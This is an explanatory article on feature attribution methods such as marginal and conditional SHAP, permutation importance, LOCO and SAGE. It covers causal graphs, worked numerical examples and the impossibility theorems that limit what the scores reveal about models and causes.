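# What feature attributions can reveal about causes, given the impossibility theorems for causal discovery and conditional-independence testing

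## Feature attributions, causal graphs and a worked dataset

A feature attribution is a set of scores that divides the credit for one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs, called features. If a model estimates a patient's risk of dying within five years, an attribution might assign most of that estimate to age, some to blood pressure and almost none to income. In symbols, an attribution method takes a model f and an input x = (x1, …, xd) and returns d numbers, one per feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls attribution one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and the people who use them.

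Many people who use feature attributions want to learn about the world and care little about the model. A researcher trains a model to predict an outcome Y, finds feature X at the top of the ranking, and concludes that X causes Y because the scores look like a division of responsibility. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) lists unjustified causal readings among the standard mistakes. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods compute associations, which support causal conclusions only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

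Mathematical results also limit what feature attributions can reveal about causes. Without assumptions about the data, no useful test can establish whether two variables are still related after accounting for a third. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) defines causal discovery as the recovery of causal structure from observational or experimental data. With observational data, causal discovery can in general identify only a set of candidate structures. Widely used attribution methods can fail to answer what-if questions even about the model whose predictions they explain.

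### Shapley values and the two versions of SHAP

The most common feature attributions are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned it into a method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

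To find the share of feature i, pick a subset S of the other features. Work out what the model would predict on average with only S present, then with S and i present, and take the difference. The Shapley value is the weighted average of that difference over all possible subsets:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all n features, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are present. If features are added one at a time in random order, the factorial weight is the probability that exactly the features in S are added before i. With two features there are two orders, so each difference gets a weight of one half.

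The shares always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require that an absent feature get zero, and that a feature's score never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Only the Shapley formula meets all three requirements, but this uniqueness holds only for a given v, and the theorem does not determine which v to use.

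The choice matters because an ordinary model cannot run when features are missing from its input. There are two common ways to fill in the missing values.

- **Marginal SHAP** draws the absent features from their own joint distribution and ignores the values of the present ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- **Conditional SHAP** draws them from their distribution given the present ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

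Much of the literature calls the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then approximated it with the marginal one, assuming for simplicity that the features are independent. When the features are dependent, the two versions generally give different scores.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a toy case in which marginal and conditional SHAP disagree. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores its second input. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. For the input (1, 1), the prediction exceeds the average by 0.5. Marginal SHAP attributes all 0.5 to X1. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.25 to each input, even though the model never uses X2, because knowing X2 is as informative as knowing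 X1.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on records of 25,535 people from a US health survey. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then scored all five variables with both versions of SHAP. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, but conditional SHAP gave it a clearly nonzero score because it correlates with features the model uses.

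Researchers disagree about which version is right. The linear explainer in the SHAP software can compute either, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies both to prediction tasks built from US census data. Saying only that "SHAP ranked the feature first" omits which version was used, and that choice can change the scores.

Both versions of SHAP are local, meaning they explain one prediction at a time. Researchers also use importance scores for a whole model or dataset. Molnar and colleagues distinguish scores that measure a feature's effect on the prediction from scores that measure its contribution to the model's accuracy, and the two can conflict. A simple score of the second kind is the rise in error when an analyst removes a feature and refits the model.

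### Causal graphs and interventions

Stating what it would mean for X to cause Y requires a description of the process that produced the data, and a causal graph provides one. Its nodes are variables, an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B, and no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, where arrows run from the gas level and the igniter to the flame, and from the flame to how well the meat cooks. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the flame were left out, the gas level would be a direct cause of how well the meat cooks.

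A structural causal model also gives each variable an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and a random noise term. For the grill, which has no noise, one equation is flame = gas level × igniter, where igniter is 1 when someone presses it and 0 otherwise. The graph shows which variables enter each equation but not the equation's form.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. In the model, one replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it is an intervention on the flame, which affects how the meat cooks but not the gas level. *Observing* a low flame, however, is evidence that the gas is low. Randomized trials are interventions in this sense because a coin flip, rather than the patient's education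 or insurance, decides who takes the drug. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X changes the probabilities of Y.

The best-known reason two variables can be associated without either causing the other is a confounder, a common cause of both. Age turns hair grey and raises the risk of heart disease, so grey hair predicts heart disease, but dyeing it doesn't lower the risk.

A missing connection between two variables in a causal graph corresponds statistically to conditional independence. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, X gives no further information about Y. The independences to expect depend on how the arrows meet, and Zhu and colleagues distinguish three arrangements of three variables.

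- **Chain**, A → B → C. Gas level affects flame, which affects cooking. For someone who knows the flame, the gas level adds nothing about the meat.
- **Fork**, A ← B → C. This is the confounder again. Among people of exactly the same age, grey hair no longer predicts heart disease, if age is the only link between them.
- **Collider**, A → B ← C. Here the pattern reverses. A and C start out independent and can become dependent once one knows B.

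Colliders cause the most trouble for attributions, and Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, supply a good example. A patient ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The glucose reading follows the equation

G = 85 + 0.4 C + 40 Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast (average 60, standard deviation 25), Y is 1 for a diabetic and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent by construction, and both have arrows into G.

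Now suppose the reading is 129. After an average breakfast, the expected reading is 109 for a healthy patient and 149 for a diabetic. Since 129 is exactly halfway between the two, the probability of diabetes stays at 15 percent. After a breakfast with an intake of 110, the expected reading for a healthy patient is 129, so the large breakfast explains the reading away and the probability of diabetes falls below 0.01 percent. Martin and Haufe computed Shapley values for this setup and found that a high carbohydrate intake received negative scores. If those scores were causal effects, eating more carbohydrates would protect against diabetes.

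The rule that covers graphs of any size is d-separation. A path is any sequence of adjoining arrows, whichever way they point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if either of these holds:

- the path runs through a member of Z at which the arrows form a chain or a fork;
- the path contains a collider, and neither that collider nor anything downstream of it belongs to Z.

A set Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. In the breakfast graph, the empty set d-separates C from Y, but {G} does not, because conditioning on G opens the path between them. Conditioning on a variable downstream of G, such as a doctor's note of the reading, would also open the path.

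Two assumptions connect graphs with data. Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it, given its direct causes. For example, once we know the gas level and the state of the igniter, knowing the position of the gas knob doesn't help us predict the flame. For graphs without cycles, this is equivalent to requiring that variables d-separated by a set of other variables in the graph are conditionally independent given that set in the data. The condition follows mathematically if the noise terms in the structural equations are independent. It can fail if the graph omits a common cause, so Zhu and colleagues list the absence of unobserved confounders as a separate assumption, which they call sufficiency.

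Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, says that every conditional independence in the data corresponds to a d-separation in the graph, and none comes from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose exercise lowers weight by burning calories and raises it by stimulating appetite, and the two effects are exactly equal in size. Exercise and weight would then be independent in the data despite the two causal routes between them, and faithfulness would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that in linear models such exact cancellations occupy a set of measure zero, so randomly chosen coefficients produce one with probability zero. It still treats faithfulness as a methodological principle, because nothing in the concept of causation rules out a cancellation. The principle is hard to do without because the Markov condition allows an inference from a graph to independences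 in data, and a researcher who starts with data needs to infer the graph from the independences.

### Three correlated variables

Take three variables X1, X2 and Y. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and together they follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. Their correlations are

corr(X1, Y) = 0.6, corr(X2, Y) = 0.8, corr(X1, X2) = 0.48.

For Gaussian variables, the means, variances and correlations fix the entire distribution, so someone who knows these numbers exactly learns nothing more from further observations of the three variables.

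The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2 with the smallest expected squared error. With Gaussian variables the best predictor is linear, f = b1 X1 + b2 X2, and its error must be uncorrelated with both features (otherwise one could reduce the error by adjusting a coefficient). That gives two equations:

0.6 = b1 + 0.48 b2
0.8 = 0.48 b1 + b2

Their solution is b1 = (0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.216 / 0.7696 = 0.281, and b2 = (0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.512 / 0.7696 = 0.665. The best predictor is therefore

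f = 0.281 X1 + 0.665 X2.

At the point (1, 1), where both features are one standard deviation above their means, the prediction is 0.946. The average prediction is 0, so an attribution divides 0.946 between the two features.

In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP score is its coefficient times its distance from its mean (Lundberg and Lee; Chen and colleagues). Both features are 1 above their means, so their scores equal their coefficients, 0.281 for X1 and 0.665 for X2, and sum to 0.946.

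**Conditional SHAP.** This version needs the expected prediction for each subset of features. With neither feature present it is 0. With X1 = 1 alone, the expected value of X2 is 0.48, and the expected prediction is 0.281 + 0.665 × 0.48 = 0.600. With X2 = 1 alone it is 0.665 + 0.281 × 0.48 = 0.800. With both it is 0.946. Each feature's score is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

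φ1 = ½ (0.600 − 0) + ½ (0.946 − 0.800) = 0.373
φ2 = ½ (0.800 − 0) + ½ (0.946 − 0.600) = 0.573

These values also sum to 0.946. Compared with marginal SHAP, 0.092 of credit moves from X2 to X1, because X1 now gets credit for the information it carries about X2. Chen and colleagues observed the same shift in simulations with three Gaussian features, where correlation split the credit between the correlated features.

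With both features, the expected squared error is 1 − (0.281 × 0.6 + 0.665 × 0.8) = 0.299. Without X1, the best predictor is 0.8 X2, and its error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.360. Without X2, the best predictor is 0.6 X1, and its error is 1 − 0.6² = 0.640. Dropping X1 therefore raises the error by 0.061, and dropping X2 raises it by 0.341.

The point (1, 1) is a convenient choice. At (1, 0), where X2 is at its mean, X1 ranks ahead of X2, with marginal scores of 0.281 and 0 and conditional scores of 0.440 and −0.160. The usual remedy is to average the absolute scores over the whole distribution, as in the third and fourth rows of the table.

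| Score | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP at (1, 1) | 0.281 | 0.665 |
| Conditional SHAP at (1, 1) | 0.373 | 0.573 |
| Marginal SHAP, average absolute size | 0.224 | 0.531 |
| Conditional SHAP, average absolute size | 0.329 | 0.535 |
| Rise in squared error after dropping the feature and refitting | 0.061 | 0.341 |

X2 ranks first in every row. The correlations are exact and the predictor is the best possible one, so neither sampling error nor a poor fit explains the ranking. But several causal graphs generate exactly these correlations, so it is unclear whether the ranking can be used to tell which of the two features, if either, causes Y. Someone who interprets the scores causally would still name X2 as the main cause of Y and X1 as a lesser one.

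## Decide whether the question is about the model or about the world

"X2 is the main cause of Y" can answer either the model question (what makes the model output this number) or the world question (what makes the outcome happen). In the worked dataset, the model question has an exact answer: raising the input X1 by 1 while leaving X2 alone raises the prediction by 0.281. We can't tell from this coefficient whether Y itself would change if someone raised X1 in reality.

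A feature can affect a model's estimate without affecting the condition being estimated. Suppose a model estimates the probability of diabetes from a blood glucose reading. Entering a higher reading raises the estimate, so the reading is a cause of the estimate. A large breakfast also raises the reading, and with it the estimate, but it doesn't cause diabetes. In the body, the disease affects the reading, not the other way around.

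The question about the model is easier because its causal graph is already known. Every input has an arrow into the output, no arrow runs back, and there can be no hidden confounders because the output depends only on the inputs. Anyone who can run the model can also intervene on it by changing one input and running it again. Since there are no unknown arrows for causal discovery to recover, its impossibility results, and those for conditional-independence testing, do not limit how well this question can be answered.

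This holds only for someone who can run the model. An auditor with only a log of past inputs and outputs is limited to observational data. If two inputs were always equal in the log, the auditor can't tell which one the model used.

Some practical questions are about both the model and the world. For example, a rejected loan applicant might ask what to do differently. Paying off a credit card might change three of the model's inputs at once. How the payment would change those inputs is a question about the world, and how the new inputs would change the decision is a question about the model.

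### Which version of SHAP answers the model question

Janzing and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that marginal SHAP is the right version and that the conditional version rests on a mistake. They separate two things that usually have the same value: the true feature of the person or object, and the number that someone plugs into the algorithm. Normally the true feature determines the input. An intervention on the model cuts that link for some inputs and sets them to chosen values x_S. Nothing happens to the other inputs, which keep their natural joint distribution. The expected output after the intervention is therefore

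E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

and the right-hand side is the v(S) of marginal SHAP. The conditional version uses E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] instead, which also includes what the observed values reveal about the other features. That is the right quantity for someone who *sees* X_S = x_S and the wrong one for someone who sets it.

The derivation does not require knowing how the true features affect one another. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* accordingly describes marginal SHAP as an intervention under a "flat" causal graph. Marginal SHAP leaves out the effects that one feature has through another, so *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a causal graph of the features to the calculation.

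Janzing and colleagues backed the argument with experiments on linear models, where they took the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the correct attribution. In one experiment, they randomly drew four of the 561 features in a smartphone dataset, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. They report that marginal scores were closer to the correct values than conditional scores were. But for a linear model, the "correct" value is by definition the marginal SHAP score. The experiment therefore measures how far apart the two versions are, and only the causal argument supports the marginal version.

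Those who prefer conditional SHAP object that marginal SHAP fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, which can produce combinations that never occur, such as a two-metre toddler. Such inputs are absent from the training data, so the model's output on them can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues report this objection from earlier work, which called such inputs "impossible data points".

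The toy case with two inputs that are always equal makes the objection precise. The original model was f(x1, x2) = x1. Compare it with

g(x1, x2) = x1 + 10 (x1 − x2).

Whenever the inputs are equal, the bracket is zero and g gives the same output as f, so no observation will distinguish the two models. But their marginal SHAP scores at (1, 1) are 0.5 and 0 for f, and 5.5 and −5.0 for g. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each input in both models, because it evaluates the model only on inputs that occur.

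Whether that is a defect of marginal SHAP depends on which inputs can reach the model. On the input (1, 0), f returns 1 and g returns 11. If someone can submit that input, the marginal scores correctly reflect a difference between the two programs. If no such input ever reaches the model, the difference dominates the scores even though it never affects a prediction.

Chen and colleagues concluded that neither version is right in general. In their terms, marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data". They ran one experiment in support of each.

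For the model side, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending platform LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, then set up to ten of the top features to their means, one by one. The predicted log odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment) fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was to be expected, because logistic regression is linear in the log odds. Moving a feature to its mean changes the log odds by exactly its marginal score, so no other ranking can lower them faster.

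The experiment for the data side bears more directly on causes. It used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes, out of 1,000, plus noise. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep one feature from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 causal genes than ranking by marginal SHAP, and both did better than chance. Conditional SHAP shares credit among correlated genes, so a causal gene that the lasso dropped can still rank high. The advantage came partly from the lasso, though. With an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, marginal SHAP also recovered more of the causal genes.

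This is not evidence that conditional SHAP finds causes. An attribution that is "true to the data" reflects correlations, which are dangerous to read as causal when the response may affect a gene or an unrecorded variable may influence both. The simulation excluded these possibilities, since every causal relation ran from the genes to the response.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an ongoing debate about when to use which version, and notes that the conditional version requires conditional expectations that are hard to estimate. For questions about the model, the argument of Janzing and colleagues seems stronger, as long as the user means an intervention on the inputs and accepts that some of the tested inputs are artificial.

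### An impossibility theorem for the model question

Choosing the right version of SHAP doesn't guarantee a right answer, even about the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that a large class of attribution methods, including marginal SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a given input.

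They treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user has an input x and a yes-or-no question about the model f, for example whether the output falls if a certain feature goes up a little. The null hypothesis is that it rises, and the alternative is that it falls. The user sees the attribution and applies some rule to it, such as "reject the null hypothesis if the score is negative". The rule may also be random. Two numbers measure its quality:

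- **Specificity** is the probability that the rule keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, in the worst case over all models for which it is true.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability that the rule rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, in the worst case over all models for which it is false.

A perfect rule has sensitivity 1 and specificity 1. A rule that ignores the attribution and rejects with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which add up to 1. By the theorem, every rule that relies on the attribution also has sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

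The bound applies to methods with two properties. *Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. *Linearity*, in the form the proof needs, concerns models that are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = f1(x1) + … + fd(xd). In such a model, feature j must get the score it would get from fj alone. Together they fix the score completely for a model of this kind:

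φj = fj(xj) − E[fj(Xj)].

Marginal SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference point to the input.

The theorem also assumes that the user is asking about the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of x, while the data distribution puts some probability outside that neighbourhood. Its second assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include piecewise-linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments joined at kinks. Neural networks easily meet this second assumption.

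Suppose two models use a single feature X, which is spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the input of interest is x = 3. Model A is the straight line A(x) = x − 2, which averages 0 and equals 1 at x = 3. Model B rises steeply and then falls, with B(x) = 3x − 4 up to x = 2 and B(x) = 4 − x from there on. The signed area under B's graph is −2 between 0 and 2 and +2 between 2 and 4, so B also averages 0, and it also equals 1 at x = 3.

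With a single feature, a complete method must give that feature the prediction minus the average, which is 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. Raising the input from 3 to 3.5 increases model A's output to 1.5 and decreases model B's to 0.5. Since both models get the same score, any deterministic rule based on the score returns the same verdict for both and is wrong about one of them. A random rule that rejects with probability p whenever the score is 1 is right about B with probability p and about A with probability 1 − p, just like the coin.

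Two more models with an average of 0 complete the picture.

| Model | Up to x = 2 | From x = 2 on | Score at x = 3 | Slope at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x − 2 | x − 2 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 3x − 4 | 4 − x | 1 | −1 |
| C | 2x − 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 − x | x − 3 | 0 | +1 |

The feature gets a score of 1 in model C, even though small changes to it don't affect the output, and a score of 0 in model D, even though the output changes by the same amount as the feature.

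The proof generalises this trick. It allows any behaviour inside the neighbourhood of x, then adds straight segments outside it to raise or lower the model's average until f(x) minus the average equals a chosen score. Doing this separately for each feature and adding up the pieces gives the chosen scores, by linearity. Two models can therefore have identical attributions even though one satisfies the null hypothesis and the other violates it. A rule that rejects with probability p for that attribution has specificity at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p.

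The problem is that the score compares the prediction at x with predictions across the whole dataset, while the user wants to compare it with predictions at nearby inputs. In a model with kinks, changing the curve far from x can give the score any value while the curve near x stays the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply this result to two common uses of attributions. One is algorithmic recourse, which means telling people how to change their data to get a better decision. An applicant who learns that income contributed +1 to a score can't tell whether the model is A or B, and in B a higher income makes the score worse. The other is the search for spurious features, which a model should not rely on, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray. The user wants to know whether the model reacts to the feature at all near x, but models C and D show that neither a zero nor a nonzero attribution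 is enough to tell.

The theorem shows only that attribution methods can fail, and that failure may be a worst case. But Bilodeau and colleagues point out that researchers have already seen many failures of these methods in practice. The problem can arise even when nobody trains a model to deceive a SHAP plot, because ordinary models have kinks and bends.

Their remedy is simply to state the question exactly and then run the model. Computing the output at 3 and at 3.5 shows whether it rises when the feature goes from 3 to 3.5, and these two evaluations separate A from B with certainty. Questions about a whole region need more evaluations. If the model fails on 1 percent of a region, 300 randomly chosen points will all miss the bad part with a probability of about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). Even 20,000 evaluations, at a millisecond each, would take only 20 seconds.

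Stating the question also removes much of the disagreement over methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Without a stated question, we can't tell which explanation was right.

The theorem does not cover several cases. For example, if the user knows that the model is linear, dividing a feature's marginal SHAP score by the feature's distance from its mean gives the exact slope, unless the feature is at its mean, where the score is zero whatever the slope.

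Gradients are also exempt, within limits. The gradient is the list of the model's slopes at x. It isn't a complete attribution, and it gives the exact effect of infinitesimal changes on the output. For larger changes it can mislead. At x = 1.9, model B has a slope of +3, but increasing x to 3 lowers the output from 1.7 to 1.

Conditional SHAP moves credit between correlated features, so it isn't linear in the form the theorem requires, and the theorem doesn't cover it. This is not a reason to prefer it, because when the features are independent, or when there is only one, it coincides with the version of SHAP that the theorem does cover and fails on the same examples.

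The theorem concerns what an attribution can reveal about the model f, not causes in the world. Even a user who learned f perfectly by querying the model would still not know whether raising X1 changes Y.

### Features inside a neural network

Researchers who study large language models often want to know which internal quantities, not just which inputs, produce an output. These quantities include activations, the numbers that the network's inner layers compute. Their question is still about the model. They have the whole network and can overwrite any activation in the middle of a run, but it is difficult to decide what counts as a feature.

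Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about model internals by Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", whose rungs are associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Their running example is refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request. If certain activations in one layer predict refusal, that is an association, and an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is an intervention effect for the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim is that a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with.

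Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the narrowest case. If the network involves no randomness, one can rerun the same prompt with the altered activation and observe the output. Their argument is strongest on what the altered activation means, which the rerun can't show.

Raw activations are hard to interpret one by one, so researchers often translate them into other coordinates. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the features. Many different sets of features can do about equally well on this objective, so a low error doesn't prove that the autoencoder found the features the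 network actually uses.

Attribution scores can depend on which variables we use to describe a network's state. Let a network's output be a1 + a2, where both activations average zero, and take a run in which both equal 1. Marginal SHAP gives each a score of 1. We can also describe the same state with u = a1 + a2 and w = a1 − a2, from which we can recover a1 and a2. The output is now u, so u gets a score of 2 and w gets 0. Experiments support both sets of scores, since setting a1 to zero halves the output and setting w to zero leaves it unchanged. A preference for sparse features excludes some of these alternative descriptions, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can remain.

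The missing property is called identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence rules out all but one of its possible values. Joshi and colleagues look for conditions that provide identifiability in causal representation learning, which studies when one can recover underlying causal variables from raw measurements. One method, the sparse shift autoencoder, trains on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, the method can't separate them.

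The same scrutiny applies to two common interventions, activation patching and steering. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. If the output changes, the patched components are enough to shift the behaviour, but they may not be necessary, and other components might do the same. Steering adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the activations. If the model becomes more polite, the vector can be used to control politeness, though it may combine several concepts and may work through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

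Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often published claims go beyond such evidence. About half could be read as asserting more than the method had established, typically because they used verbs like "encodes" or "mediates". This was a pilot study, and the result depends heavily on how one reads those verbs.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) tests SHAP in this setting by comparing SHAP scores for sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of ablating the features (switching them off) in 100 sentences. With a linear model, scores computed for each sentence had a faithfulness of 0.414 for the size of the effects, against −0.269 for scores averaged over sentences. Much of this advantage came from differences in which features were active in each sentence, and controlling for activity reversed it,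 to 0.202 against 0.285. For the *direction* of the effects, the sentence-level scores still did better with the control, at 0.144 against −0.311. These agreements are weak. Since the ablations are available anyway, a researcher who wants to know how a feature affects the output is better off running them, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise for inputs.

### From the model to the data

Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) showed in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* that the axioms behind SHAP conflict with the idea that if a model predicts perfectly, its importance scores are also those of the phenomenon. Scientists who train a model to learn about the world usually hope that a good enough model can stand in for the data in this way.

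Data-model consistency requires each feature to have the same score for the model as for the data whenever the model predicts the target without error. A theorem shows that a score can satisfy both this requirement and the SHAP axioms only if no set of features has any value for the data, in which case every feature scores zero.

To see the idea of the proof, suppose a dataset contains each person's height in both centimetres and inches, and height determines the target. One perfect model uses only the centimetres, so inches get a score of zero in that model and, by consistency, in the data. Another uses only the inches, so centimetres also get zero in the data. But the scores have to add up to the total value of the features, so that total must be zero, even though height predicts the target perfectly.

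Perfectly duplicated features are rare, but near-duplicates are common, for instance when a dataset records both the mean and the maximum of the same measurement. Harel and colleagues give the example of a lasso and a ridge regression fitted to data with two identical features. The two models make the same predictions, but the lasso puts all the importance on one feature, while ridge regression, which prefers many small coefficients to one large one, divides it equally. Marginal SHAP likewise gives different scores to the models f and g from the toy case, even though their predictions agree. Conditional SHAP gives both models the same scores, but only by crediting an input that f doesn't use.

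To measure a feature's importance across a dataset, some researchers favour a score called MCI, which is the largest contribution the feature makes when added to any subset of the others. Taking the largest contribution prevents a correlated feature from hiding its importance. In a companion theorem, Harel and colleagues proved that a feature's MCI for a whole dataset doesn't always equal the average of its MCI scores for single predictions. Suppose that for half the people, feature 1 contributes 1 on its own and 0 once feature 2 is present, and for the other half, it contributes 0 on its own and 1 once feature 2 is present. Its MCI is then 1 for each person, so the average is also 1. Across the whole population, however, it contributes 0.5 on its own and 0.5 after feature 2, so its MCI is 0.5.

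Harel and colleagues say these axioms aren't the only possible set. A researcher can drop the axiom that unused features get a score of zero, or score features for the data and ignore the model. Either change removes the contradiction but doesn't answer the question about the world, as another of their examples shows. In it, smoking causes cancer and also makes people chew gum, and doctors recommend gum for earaches. The dataset records gum, earaches and cancer, but not smoking.

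Gum is a collider here, like the glucose reading in the breakfast example. A model that predicts cancer from earaches alone correctly gives them zero importance. Once the model also uses gum, an earache lowers the predicted risk, and a careless reader would conclude that earaches protect against cancer. This can happen even when the model is the best possible one and the score is perfectly faithful to both the model and the data. According to Harel and colleagues, such cases can't be resolved without additional information about the world.

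## Turn the importance score into a statement about dependence

A model that predicts Y well has captured some relationship between Y and its inputs. To learn about the world from the model, we first have to translate its importance scores into statements about that relationship, such as "X1 and Y are dependent" or "X1 and Y are conditionally independent given X2". Causal discovery starts from such statements and cannot use a bare score such as 0.061. For now, we assume unlimited data, so that every average is exact. Whether a finite sample can support the same statements is a separate problem.

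Different importance scores translate into different statements about dependence. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a data scientist who predicts daily bike rentals from 12 features such as temperature, season and humidity. She uses a random forest (an average of many decision trees), which explains 90 percent of the variance in the test data. When she computes two common importance scores, they rank the features differently because they measure different kinds of dependence, not because either computation is wrong.

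### Three kinds of dependence

Ewald and colleagues distinguish three relations between a feature X and the outcome Y.

- **Unconditional dependence.** X carries information about Y for someone who knows no other feature.
- **Dependence given all other features.** X carries information about Y that the remaining features together lack.
- **Dependence given a chosen set.** X carries information about Y beyond a set G of features that the analyst picks.

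A doctor who measures several biomarkers may want to know which ones are related to the disease at all, whether an expensive one still improves the prediction once she has all the others, or whether two cheap ones could replace it.

Unconditional dependence doesn't imply dependence given the other features. Let Y equal X1, and let X2 be X1 plus some noise. X2 is strongly associated with Y, but it adds no information about Y once you know X1.

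The reverse implication fails too, and the standard example is exclusive-or. X1 and X2 are independent fair coins, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Given X1 alone, the probability that Y = 1 is still one half, so X1 and Y are independent, as are X2 and Y. But given X2, X1 determines Y.

So no score can be zero exactly when X and Y are independent and also zero exactly when they are independent given the other features. An analyst has to choose which kind of independence a zero should indicate. The choice does not matter in the worked dataset, because both features depend on Y in both senses. Each is correlated with Y, and each has a non-zero coefficient in the best predictor, which for Gaussian variables means that it depends on Y given the other feature.

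### How the scores remove a feature

The scores below all compare the model's error with and without a feature. They differ in how they take the feature away.

- **Permutation feature importance (PFI)** shuffles the feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. Shuffling breaks the feature's link with Y and also its links with the other features.
- **Conditional feature importance (CFI)** replaces each value with a random draw from the feature's distribution given the other features. This preserves the links among the features.
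- **Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO)** drops the feature, refits the model and measures the rise in error.
- **Leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI)** fits a model on the feature alone and measures how much it improves on the best constant prediction.
- **SAGE** (Shapley additive global importance) applies the Shapley formula to the error instead of to a single prediction. Here v(S) is the reduction in expected error when the model has the features in S rather than none. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced it. The conditional version fills in absent features as conditional SHAP does.

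For a chosen set G, the natural score is the drop in error when the analyst adds X to a model fitted on G. This score is LOCI when G is empty and LOCO when G contains all the other features. If each model is optimal, meaning it has the lowest expected error of any function of its features, the conditional SAGE value is a weighted average of this score over every possible G.

In the worked dataset, with squared error, the scores are as follows.

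| Score | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| PFI | 0.158 | 0.885 |
| CFI | 0.121 | 0.681 |
| LOCO | 0.061 | 0.341 |
| LOCI | 0.360 | 0.640 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.210 | 0.490 |

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) proved in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that CFI is exactly twice LOCO for every optimal model under squared error. LOCO in effect replaces the feature with the best guess from the other features, while CFI replaces it with a random draw, whose squared error is on average twice as large. In the limit of unlimited data, the two scores measure the same thing, though some textbooks say they can't be compared because only LOCO refits the model.

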